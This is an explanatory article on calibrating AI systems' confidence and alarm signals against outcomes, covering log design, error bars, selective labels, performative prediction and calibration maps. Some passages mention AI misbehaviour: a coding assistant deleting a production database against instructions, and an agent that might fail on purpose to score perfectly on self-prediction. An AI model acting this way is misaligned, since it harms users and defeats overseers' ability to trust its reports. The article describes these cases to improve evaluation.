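# Calibrating an AI system's intuitive signals against outcomes and measuring the accuracy of each source

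## Intuitive signals in AI systems and what calibrating them means

Many AI systems produce quick indications of how something will turn out. For example, a language model may attach 80% confidence to an answer, or a monitoring tool may raise an alarm about a task that is still running. An indication is an intuitive signal if it relates to a later outcome that nobody knows yet, takes little effort compared with working the outcome out, and comes without reasons. Calibrating the signal means converting it into a probability that matches observed outcomes, so that about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability of success turn out well.

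A signal's source is the mechanism that produces it, such as a prompt that asks the model for a confidence level or a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. The outcome is what later happened, which the evaluator codes by a rule fixed in advance, usually as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A system often has several sources, and their readings of the same case can differ, so the evaluator has to record which source produced each reading.

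The word "intuitive" comes from psychology. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein use it for judgments that come to mind on their own, without awareness of the cues behind them or any check on whether those cues are valid. They endorse a definition by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation gives access to something in memory, which supplies the answer. A machine can do this whether or not it experiences anything, so the term doesn't imply that it does or doesn't. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a "functional" feeling of knowing and add that their method does not reproduce or validate the human process. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about the emotion-like patterns they found inside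 a model in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*.

### Kinds of signal

The most familiar kind of signal is stated confidence, the probability of being right that a language model gives when asked. Anyone who can read the model's text can obtain it, for almost any task. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), its weakness is that it changes with the wording of the prompt and mixes how uncertain the model is internally with how accurately its words express that uncertainty.

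Feeling of knowing is a model's estimate, made before it answers, of whether it can answer correctly. Fu and colleagues ask a model "Can you answer this question correctly?", take the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word, and divide the first by the sum of the two. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" of 0.2, the reading is 0.75. When they repeated a similar question at successive points in a model's own written solution to a mathematics problem, the readings drifted towards 0 or 1, but they did not test whether the readings also became more accurate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence before and after solving and mostly finds the later reading better, so the record has to show when each reading was taken.

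Token probabilities are available without asking the model how confident it is. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Since long answers have small products, evaluators often take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens.

Other signals come from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations while the model is left unchanged. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes to estimate whether a model's forecast of a news event would prove correct. An emotion vector also uses activations, but it is built without data on outcomes. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short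 stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. The result is a direction for each emotion, such as "calm" or "desperate", and the signal is how strongly the model's current activations point that way. A shorter account of the same work, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), suggests that a spike in desperation or panic could serve as an early warning of misbehaviour. The stories used to build the vector contain no information about how often such a spike precedes misbehaviour, so calibration has to measure that.

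Some AI systems have a separate component for quick answers. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes an architecture in which fast solvers start automatically on every problem, rely only on past experience and return a solution with a confidence attached. A slower solver, which reasons about the problem, runs only when a supervising component calls it. In a version that navigates a grid, the fast solver looks up what happened on earlier trips through the current square and picks the move with the highest expected reward. This expected reward is a learned value estimate, a number that summarises how well things went after similar choices.

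These readings are on different scales. A value estimate is in units of reward, an emotion vector gives a length along a direction, and neither is a probability. A stated confidence of 80% is expressed as a probability, but it is still a raw reading until someone compares it with outcomes.

### Base rate, calibration and discrimination

*Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists to methods for checking forecasts, gives a made-up example in which it rains on 105 of the 365 days in a year. The base rate of rain, meaning the share of days on which it rains whatever the forecast, is then 29%. A forecaster who announces a 29% chance of rain every morning is calibrated, because it rains on 29% of the days with that forecast. But the forecast is useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella on a particular day, because it is the same every day. It lacks discrimination, the ability to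 separate the cases in which the outcome occurs from those in which it does not.

The official forecasts in the guide's example do better. They predict rain on 120 days, and it rains on 82 of those, or 68%. On the other 245 days it rains 23 times, or 9%. A forecaster who announced 68% on the first group of days and 9% on the second would be calibrated and would also discriminate between wet and dry days. A forecaster who announced 99% on the same 120 days and 60% on the rest would discriminate equally well, but both probabilities would be far too high.

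One of these faults is easier to fix than the other. Anyone with a record of the last forecaster's predictions and their outcomes can correct new predictions by reading 99% as 68% and 60% as 9%. Relabelling doesn't help with the forecaster who always gives 29%, because every forecast would still be the same.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a language model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue as to which answers are wrong. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, not of a single one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a system whose confidence signal is well calibrated but has weak discrimination, meaning that it does not separate right answers from wrong ones well. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its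 least confident answers, the system has to discard 52% of its correct answers.

The vocabulary varies between fields. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability" and the constant base-rate forecast "climatology". Researchers who study metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, call discrimination "sensitivity" (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026, *Metacognition in LLMs*).

### When intuition deserves trust

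Psychologists have long asked when a person's quick judgment is worth acting on. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree when they began their joint article, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting intuitive errors and Klein had spent much of his documenting intuitive successes. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single course of action and needed no other. Research in his field also described nurses in neonatal intensive care who recognised dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman's formative experience, by contrast, was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could predict how each would do, even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity.

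Kahneman and Klein trace the difference to two conditions. The environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between identifiable cues and the events that follow. The judge must also have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with fast, clear feedback. Fires and infections meet the first condition fairly well, while the future price of a single stock and the long-run course of politics essentially do not. A high-validity environment can still involve chance. Poker has high validity because good bets pay off over time, even though any one of them can lose.

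Strong confidence in a judgment is not a reliable sign that it is accurate. Confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, so weak, redundant evidence can produce very firm judgments. The cause may differ in language models, but the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that their confidence, like people's, exceeds their accuracy on average. Skill at one task also doesn't guarantee skill at another. Auditors who are expert on accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise and regard it as the norm. This is a reason to keep a separate track record for each kind of task.

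Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician famous for diagnosing typhoid in its early stages. He felt each patient's tongue and predicted the disease, and he was invariably right because his hands carried it from patient to patient. Hogarth calls an environment wicked when its feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, accurate and plentiful feedback links each outcome to the judgment it concerns.

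The paper makes the distinction more exact by comparing the setting in which someone learns a relationship with the setting in which they apply it. In a kind environment, the two match apart from random error. The paper's example is a personnel manager who has learned from past hires that a test predicts performance. The manager has never seen how low scorers would have performed, because the firm did not hire them. The applicants may also have changed since then, and the firm may have raised its high scorers' performance by giving them excellent mentors. Larger samples might not fix these problems, because the mismatch is systematic.

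AI systems easily reproduce these problems. If a system declines to answer whenever its confidence is low, there are no outcomes to check its low readings against. If an alarm makes an operator step in, the intervention changes the outcome the alarm predicted. Updating a model can also make its signals less reliable. Fu and colleagues trained seven language models on new facts. Accuracy rose in all seven, but in six of them feeling of knowing became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51%, while the probability that a correct answer had a higher reading than an incorrect one fell from 0.74 to 0.52, little better than chance.

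### What an evaluator can check for a machine

Regularity in the environment is the harder condition to establish. If a signal predicts outcomes on new cases better than the base rate does, the environment must contain some regularity that the signal reflects. If the signal fails to do so, the environment may still be regular, because the source may be missing good cues. The question can also take a long time to answer for people. When Philip Tetlock began studying experts' long-term political forecasts, the result was not obvious. Fifteen years later, it was clear that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

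Whoever trains a probe can fully inspect its opportunity to learn, because they know every case that went into it. Sarfati and colleagues, for example, used 11,835 attempts at 3,945 questions for each of two models. The learning behind a model's stated confidence is harder to inspect, because outsiders seldom know in detail what a commercial model's training rewarded. There is some reason to suspect that the feedback was poor. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model optimised for them gains by guessing.

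Consistency is easier to test in a machine than in a person, because an evaluator can run the same case several times and compare the readings. Human judges often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice, and this inconsistency explains much of the advantage simple formulas have over them.

Kahneman and Klein also set out conditions for replacing judgment with an algorithm. These apply to a calibration map, which is a function fitted on past cases that turns a raw signal into a probability. The map requires a reliable, measurable criterion and a body of similar cases, and the evaluator can check the log for both before starting. The variables must also be adequate, the benefit must justify the cost, and changing circumstances must be unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete. A log of past cases cannot establish the last condition, which is one reason to keep scoring after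 the system is in use.

### The order of work

An evaluation proceeds in six steps.

1. Record each signal before anyone knows the outcome, along with its source and the version of the system, and add the outcome when it arrives.
2. Map the raw readings to probabilities, using past cases.
3. Score the probabilities against the outcomes, for calibration and for discrimination.
4. Remove the base rate. If a system succeeds at nine tasks in ten, a signal that always predicts success is right 90% of the time and has contributed nothing.
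5. Divide the credit among the sources. Two signals that fire on the same cases can both look good alone, although the second adds little to the first.
6. Test the signal and its map, both frozen, on cases that arose afterwards. A flexible map will agree with the record that produced it even where the pattern is an accident of that record.

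## Recording signals and outcomes so that they can be scored

To score a signal, an evaluator needs at least a reading and an outcome for each case. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how well 15 models predict their own failures. For each task, they recorded the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, and its result, coded 0 or 1, and computed calibration and discrimination from these pairs. Such pairs are enough to compute a score, but interpreting it requires more information, such as whether someone intervened after seeing the reading.

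### The fields of a usable log

A usable log has eight fields for each reading. For a coding agent that rates how easy each task looks before starting, they might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Task 412, attempt 1 | Nobody can match readings to outcomes, or see that several readings come from one task |
| Source and version | Ease prompt 3, model build, tools, 20-minute limit | Readings from different systems end up in one average |
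| Raw value | 0.83 (fires at 0.75) | Nobody can refit the probabilities or try another threshold |
| Time of reading | 09:14, before the first step | A reading taken after partial results passes for a prediction |
| Action taken | Task left to run | Outcomes that somebody changed or prevented look like ordinary ones |
| Outcome rule | 1 if the hidden tests pass and nobody reverts the code within 14 days | The evaluator can pick the definition of success that flatters the signal |
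| Resolution date | 14 days after submission | Slow failures count as successes |
| Judge | Test suite 7, then a human reviewer | Nobody can check whether the judge and the signal make the same mistakes |

Every task needs a log entry, including tasks the signal did not flag. If only flagged tasks are logged, their failure rate can't be compared with that of unflagged tasks.

The version field has to cover the agent's setup as well as the model's name. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks and varied five things: the information supplied, the use of reasoning, the instruction to check the answer, the time limit and the underlying model. The information supplied affected results more than the time limit or the size of the model did. Results also varied when the setup stayed the same. The researchers ran every configuration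 five times, and in 42% of them the agent finished on some runs but not on others. The case field therefore includes the attempt number.

The resolution date matters most where failures surface slowly. Michael Manapat of the payments company Stripe describes such a case in his 2018 talk on fraud detection, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. Cardholders can take up to two months to notice and dispute a fraudulent charge, so a recent payment without a dispute may still turn out to be fraud. In his example, an evaluator working on 31 December uses no payments from after October.

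### A worked record

In an invented record, a coding agent attempts 1,000 tasks, once each, and succeeds at 700. An "ease" signal fires when a task looks easy, and an "alarm" signal fires when something looks wrong. Both can fire on the same task. Nobody acts on either signal, so every task runs to its end and has an outcome.

| Tasks | Number | Succeed | Fail | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
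| All | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| Ease fires | 600 | 480 | 120 | 80% |
| Ease does not fire | 400 | 220 | 180 | 55% |
| Alarm fires | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Alarm does not fire | 900 | 660 | 240 | 73% |

### Vague outcomes and unreliable judges

If the outcome rule is vague, someone will have to interpret it after the result is known. Evaluators often void unclear cases. Suppose a reviewer looks through the 100 tasks with an alarm and voids 20 of the successes because the instructions were ambiguous. The measured failure rate for tasks with an alarm rises from 60% to 75% (60 of 80), although the alarm is no better. Voiding 20 of the failures would have lowered the rate to 50%. To prevent this, the evaluator can write the conditions for voiding in advance, have someone who can't see the signal apply them to all 1,000 tasks, and report results with and without the voided cases.

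Partial successes also leave room for choice in scoring. *Intuition calibration data* (2026) is a small AI-generated log in which a language-model session rated research ideas from 1 to 10, froze the ratings, pursued the top-rated idea in each cycle and later graded the result. Five of the six chosen ideas had a rating of 8, and their results were graded "yes" three times, "partial yes" once and "partial" once. The success rate at that rating is 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on which grades count as success. The page discloses other problems: the same session rated the ideas and graded the results, and a later cycle partly overturned an earlier result.

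A session that grades its own predictions can make the same mistake in both the prediction and the grade. Suppose the model that produced the ease signal also judges the coding agent's work. Some wrong solutions look right to it for the same reason that the task looked easy, so it passes half of the 120 failures where the ease signal fired. The log would show 540 successes in 600 tasks, or 90%, when the true success rate is 80%. If the model judges the other 400 tasks correctly, the apparent gap in success rate between tasks with and without the signal grows from 25 percentage points to 35.

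Errors unrelated to the signal shrink the measured gap instead. A judge who gets a random 10% of outcomes wrong would record success rates of 74% with the signal and 54% without it, a gap of only 20 points. So an evaluator needs to know which cases the judge gets wrong as well as how often. The simplest check is to have someone who has not seen the signal regrade two random samples, one from the tasks where it fired and one from those where it did not.

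*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that dataset documentation describe who decided on the labels and how they were generated, and flag labels at high risk of bias. Examples include labels left to an individual's discretion and labels based on a proxy, such as using the cost of care to measure the need for it. Test results are also a proxy when they are used to label code as successful, since code can pass the tests and still fail to do what the user wanted.

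### How many cases are needed

Even a clean log gives only an estimate of how often tasks succeed when a signal fires. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the cases in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population. For an observed success rate p on n independent cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If a signal fires 50 times and 40 of those tasks succeed, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or about 0.057, and the interval runs from 69% to 91%. That range includes the agent's overall success rate of 70%, so these 50 firings don't establish that tasks are more likely to succeed when the signal fires.

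With 600 firings, as in the worked record, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many firings. A margin of 5 points around the alarm's 60% failure rate would take about 370 firings, or about 3,700 tasks, since the alarm fires on one task in ten.

The formula is unreliable when cases are few or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. *Intuition calibration data* lists only one idea with a rating of 9. That idea succeeded, and the formula would give its 100% success rate a standard error of zero. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, is more reliable in these cases. For five successes in five attempts, it gives a range of 57% to 100% for the true rate.

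Agent logs violate the independence assumption more often than any other. An agent working on one task may produce an ease reading at every step, but all the steps share one outcome. If the 50 firings came from ten tasks with five steps each, the log contains only ten independent outcomes, and the margin is about 25 points instead of 11.

Miller handles such groups with clustered standard errors. To the ordinary squared standard error he adds a term for every pair of results in the same group:

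SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different cases in the same group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. The extra terms tend to cancel if results within a group are unrelated, but if the results are identical, each group counts as one observation, as in the example with ten tasks. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points where the ordinary formula gave 0.44. On another reading test the correction was only 10%, so its size is hard to guess.

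Resampling also gives an interval for scores that have no convenient formula for one. The evaluator draws 1,000 tasks from the log at random, with replacement, and keeps all the steps of each task drawn. They then recompute the score, repeat this a thousand times or more, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual steps instead would treat one task's outcome as several independent ones and make the interval too narrow. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for such clustered intervals.

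Repeated attempts at one task also form a group. In one of Miller's examples, where the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from impossible to certain, a second attempt at every task cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Using those extra attempts on new tasks instead would halve the variance. Repetition is still useful for measuring how erratic the agent is, as in the work of Wiedmann and colleagues.

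### When acting on a signal hides the outcome

Every task in the worked record ran to its end. If the alarm instead stopped a task whenever it fired, the log would have outcomes for 900 tasks and none for the other 100, and nobody would learn how many of those 100 would have failed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant misses their hearing only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people are trying to improve.

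Counting the stopped tasks as failures would give the alarm a perfect record no matter which tasks it fired on. Leaving them out raises the agent's apparent success rate from 70% to 73% and makes the alarm impossible to score. It can also distort the ease signal's figures, because any task on which both signals fired is not counted.

Retraining a model only on the outcomes that were recorded can make its errors worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, construct a population in which everybody would have a good outcome, but a model accepts only the tenth that has a certain feature. Outcomes are recorded only for the people accepted, and retraining on them pushes the weight on the feature to the highest value allowed. This makes the model's predictions for the other 90% as pessimistic as possible. Retraining on everybody's outcomes would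 have set the weight to zero.

They handle the unknown outcomes by calculating the rate under each extreme assumption. In the worked record, the agent's success rate must lie between 66%, if all 100 stopped tasks would have failed, and 76%, if all would have succeeded. That range may be precise enough for judging the agent, but the same method gives a range of 0% to 100% for the alarm's failure rate.

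When an outcome wasn't observed, experts can sometimes estimate it. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed recovery outcome, and clinicians estimate what would have happened to the rest. The researchers evaluate the two groups separately. An evaluator could likewise ask engineers whether a stopped task would have failed. The evaluator should hide the alarm from the engineers and keep their estimates separate from observed results.

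Differences between decision-makers also provide evidence. Some judges release more defendants than others, and *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this to observe outcomes for people whom a stricter judge would have held. If some operators let a task continue after an alarm more readily than others, and tasks are assigned to them more or less at random, their records can be compared in a similar way.

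### Ignoring the signal at random

The most direct remedy is to ignore the signal in a random share of cases and record the outcomes. Manapat gives an example with made-up numbers for a system that blocks payments with a high fraud score. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above the threshold. The system blocks 95% of them and lets a random 5% through, and 4,000 of those 5,000 payments prove fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 high-scoring payments, so the high-scoring group contained an estimated 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold and went through. The system therefore identifies about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

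The same arithmetic works for the alarm if operators let one in five of the tasks that trigger it continue, chosen at random. On average, 20 tasks continue, of which 12 fail and 8 succeed. Giving each a weight of 5 recovers the original 60 failures and 40 successes, and adding the 40 to the 660 successes without an alarm recovers the overall 700. The log has to record each task's chance of continuing, because the weight is one divided by that chance.

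The choice must be random, because operators left to their own judgment would let through the alarms that looked harmless, and the alarm would then seem worse than it is. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, make the related point that patients who received a medical risk score but happened to go untreated can't take the place of a group set aside deliberately.

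Overriding the alarm on 20 tasks leads to 12 failures that the alarm would have prevented, although the agent also completes 8 tasks that it would otherwise have abandoned. The alarm's failure rate is also measured less precisely, with a margin of error of about 21 points from 20 observed outcomes, compared with 10 when all 100 tasks run. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 460 alarms at the same override rate.

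Some failures are too harmful to allow, such as one that Rabanser and colleagues cite, in which a Replit coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. For payments, Manapat's solution is to vary the chance of an override with the score, so that payments near the threshold often go through and almost certain frauds rarely do. This concentrates the overrides where the right decision is least clear. But if the system lets through one payment in 10,000 at the highest score, that payment has a weight of 10,000. Stripe's accuracy figures, computed over a moving 90-day window, jumped whenever such a payment entered or left it. If the chance of an override is zero, no weighting can recover the missing outcomes, and a test in an isolated copy of the environment may be the only safe source of evidence.

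Overrides should also apply to whole episodes. A fraudster may try one card ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends allowing or blocking all the payments in a session together. For an agent, this means making one random choice per task and keeping to it if the alarm fires again.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues analyse how many people to hold out from a risk score. Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. Women in the held-out group would not be scored and would receive the care that doctors gave before the score existed. A small group makes the next version of the score inaccurate for everybody, while a large one denies more women the benefit of the current version. Under the paper's assumptions, if the group's size is well chosen, the total harm from these two effects grows with the two-thirds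 power of the population. A hospital system eight times as large would have four times the harm, or half as much per patient. The researchers argue that refusing to hold anyone out can be the less ethical choice, because the whole population then relies on an inaccurate score.

### When a signal changes its own outcome

An action can also change an outcome without hiding it. Suppose an engineer helps the agent whenever the alarm fires and rescues half of the tasks that would have failed. If the alarm fires on 100 tasks and 60 of them would have failed, the engineer saves 30 and the log records the other 30 as failures. That 30% failure rate is close to the 27% rate across all tasks, so if the log leaves out the help, the alarm looks little better than one that fires at random.

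Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Some predictions defeat themselves, as when an alarm brings help that prevents the predicted harm. Others are self-fulfilling. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In a later survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain that a predictor can lower its error either by learning the existing pattern or by steering the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

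Perdomo and colleagues also call a model performatively stable if it is the best available predictor of the outcomes that follow from its own use, so its predictions no longer need correcting. Retraining on fresh outcomes produces a stable model if the model's influence is weak enough and the loss function, which measures its errors, is well behaved.

A stable signal, one that stays accurate when people act on it, can still be unhelpful. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. A score of 30% might prompt a milder treatment that brings the risk to 30%. The score is then accurate, but it understates how much the patient needs treatment. The outcome rule should therefore specify whether the signal predicts what happens if nobody intervenes or what happens after the usual response. Only cases where nobody intervenes, such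 as those where a random override withholds the response, can directly test the first kind of prediction.

A medical prediction can also remain accurate while its use harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the best outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped, and they die sooner than before. This widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors even better than it did before the centre used it.

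The paper proves that this can happen in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In simulations, some harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome had a higher prediction than one without it. A beneficial model's AUROC can fall, because treating high-risk patients brings their outcomes closer to everyone else's. Withdrawing a model because its AUROC fell could therefore hurt patients.

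A self-fulfilling prediction may also keep anyone from discovering that circumstances have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may fall further. If the machine then improved enough to be worth using for them, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it.

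Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, a model calibrated before deployment stays calibrated afterwards only if treatment did not change, or changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. This reasoning applies to decisions meant to change the predicted outcome. For example, an alarm meant to bring help should become less accurate as a forecast of failure when the help works. But a system that withholds low-confidence answers doesn't change whether those answers are right, so its confidence can stay calibrated and still be useful.

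The better test of such an alarm compares results with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which some caregivers have access to the model and others do not, and the researchers compare their patients' outcomes. The equivalent for a coding agent is to give the alarm to a random half of the engineering teams and count failed tasks in both halves.

### Rewarding a source for accuracy

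Performative effects also matter when developers train or select a source by its score. Evaluators usually choose a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to score best by reporting the probability it actually believes. This guarantee assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who asks for the forecast can influence the event, an assumption that *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces to a 1956 paper.

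An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how the guarantee fails. A coin's probability of heads is 0.7 plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. A forecast of 0.7 therefore makes the true probability 0.75. Repeatedly correcting the forecast to match the true probability brings both to about 0.77, where the expected squared error is 0.179. But a forecast of 0.9 raises the probability of heads to 0.8 and has an expected squared error of 0.170. The inaccurate forecast scores better because it makes the coin more predictable.

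Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, under mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score almost never matches the probability that results from it. For events with two outcomes, they construct scoring rules that bring the two as close together as desired. A closer match requires more unequal stakes, so an error near one probability might cost a human forecaster millions of dollars while the same error near another costs only cents. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the forecast and the resulting probabilities arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

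These results apply to forecasters that can predict how their forecasts affect outcomes and that exploit this. A calibration map fitted to past outcomes does neither, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that retraining procedures that treat the latest outcomes as fixed can lead to accurate forecasts. The risk is greater for an agent that developers reward for predicting its own success, because it controls much of the outcome. It could forecast failure with certainty, fail on purpose and receive a perfect score. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward forecasters for manipulating events, and proposes a class of rules that avoids this in his model. Developers can also reward the agent enough for succeeding at the task that failing on purpose never increases its total reward.

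## Turning a raw signal into a probability

An evaluator with a log of readings and their outcomes can estimate the probability that corresponds to each reading. Even a reading that looks like a probability, such as a rating of 8 out of 10 or a stated confidence of 95%, may be far too high.

In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven language models grade students' answers and rate their own confidence from 1 to 10. They rescaled each rating r to (r − 1)/9, which turns an 8 into 0.78. When they pooled these values with token probabilities, 86% of the combined values were above 0.8, although average accuracy was about 70% to 78%. Stated percentages have the same problem. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions.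 Median confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%.

A calibration map corrects a source's readings without changing the source. The evaluator fits the map on one set of past cases and checks it on another.

### Four maps for one signal

In the worked record, the ease signal fires at readings of 0.75 or more. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the readings take only five values. The last four columns show the probability of success each map assigns.

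| Reading | Tasks | Succeed | Frequency per bin | Isotonic | Platt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 150 | 75 | 50% | 50% | 51% | 44% |
| 0.65 | 250 | 145 | 58% | 58% | 63% | 59% |
| 0.80 | 200 | 164 | 82% | 79% | 71% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 250 | 190 | 76% | 79% | 78% | 78% |
| 0.97 | 150 | 126 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 88% |

The simplest map replaces each reading with the success rate in its bin, so a reading of 0.65 becomes 145/250, or 58%. A signal that is either present or absent has two bins. For the ease signal, their success rates are 80% and 55%. If readings are continuous, the evaluator has to choose the bins, often so that each holds the same number of cases. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten cases per bin. Ten cases give only a rough estimate, since a measured success rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 28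 points.

The bins at 0.80 and 0.90 are in an unexpected order, with the lower reading doing better. The difference is 6 points and its margin of error is about 7.5, so it may be chance. Isotonic regression rules out such reversals by assuming that a higher reading never means a lower probability. It finds the non-decreasing function f that minimises

Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ is the reading for case i and yᵢ is its outcome, 0 or 1. The usual procedure merges neighbouring groups that are in the wrong order, gives them their joint success rate, and repeats until no reversals remain. Here it merges two groups and assigns both (164 + 190)/(200 + 250), or 79%. As *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) explains, isotonic regression generalises binning, because it chooses the boundaries of the bins and their values together.

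Platt scaling, or logistic scaling, fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

p = σ(a × logit(c) + b), where logit(c) = ln(c/(1 − c)) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logit maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the entire number line, and σ reverses this. Logistic regression chooses the a and b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. In this example, a is 0.47 and b is 0.23. A reading of 0.90 has a logit of 2.20. Multiplying by 0.47 and adding 0.23 gives 1.26, and σ(1.26) is 0.78. A stated confidence of 100% has an infinite logit, so the evaluator must cap it first, for example at 99%.

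For an activation or a value estimate, which need not lie between 0 and 1, the same formula works without the logit: p = σ(az + b). A linear probe extends this to many activations by giving each its own weight. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2027) trained such probes on 60% of 1,800 samples per subject area and tested them on the rest.

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single adjustable number, T: p = σ(logit(c)/T). A T above 1 pulls every confidence towards 50%. The best T for the ease readings is about 1.74, which also turns 0.90 into 78%. However, no T can move a probability to or across 50%. Half of the tasks with a reading of 0.40 succeed, but the best T assigns them 44%.

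This limit is serious for weak, overconfident models. Shen proves that if every stated confidence is above 50% and accuracy is below 50%, no temperature can calibrate the model, because even an infinite temperature only lowers every confidence to 50%. Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of one set of science questions correctly, so temperature scaling had to leave an average gap of at least 24.5 points. It reduced the model's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and observed frequency across confidence bins, from 0.69 to 0.26. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.03, because b can shift all the probabilities down.

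### Which maps preserve the order of cases

AUROC depends only on how the readings rank successes against failures, so a strictly increasing map leaves it unchanged. Temperature scaling of a single confidence is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever a is positive. All 22 of Shen's fitted Platt maps had a positive a, but Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, fitted one with a = −0.30, which reverses the order of all cases. A negative a means that higher readings went with more failures, and the evaluator should investigate that before using the map.

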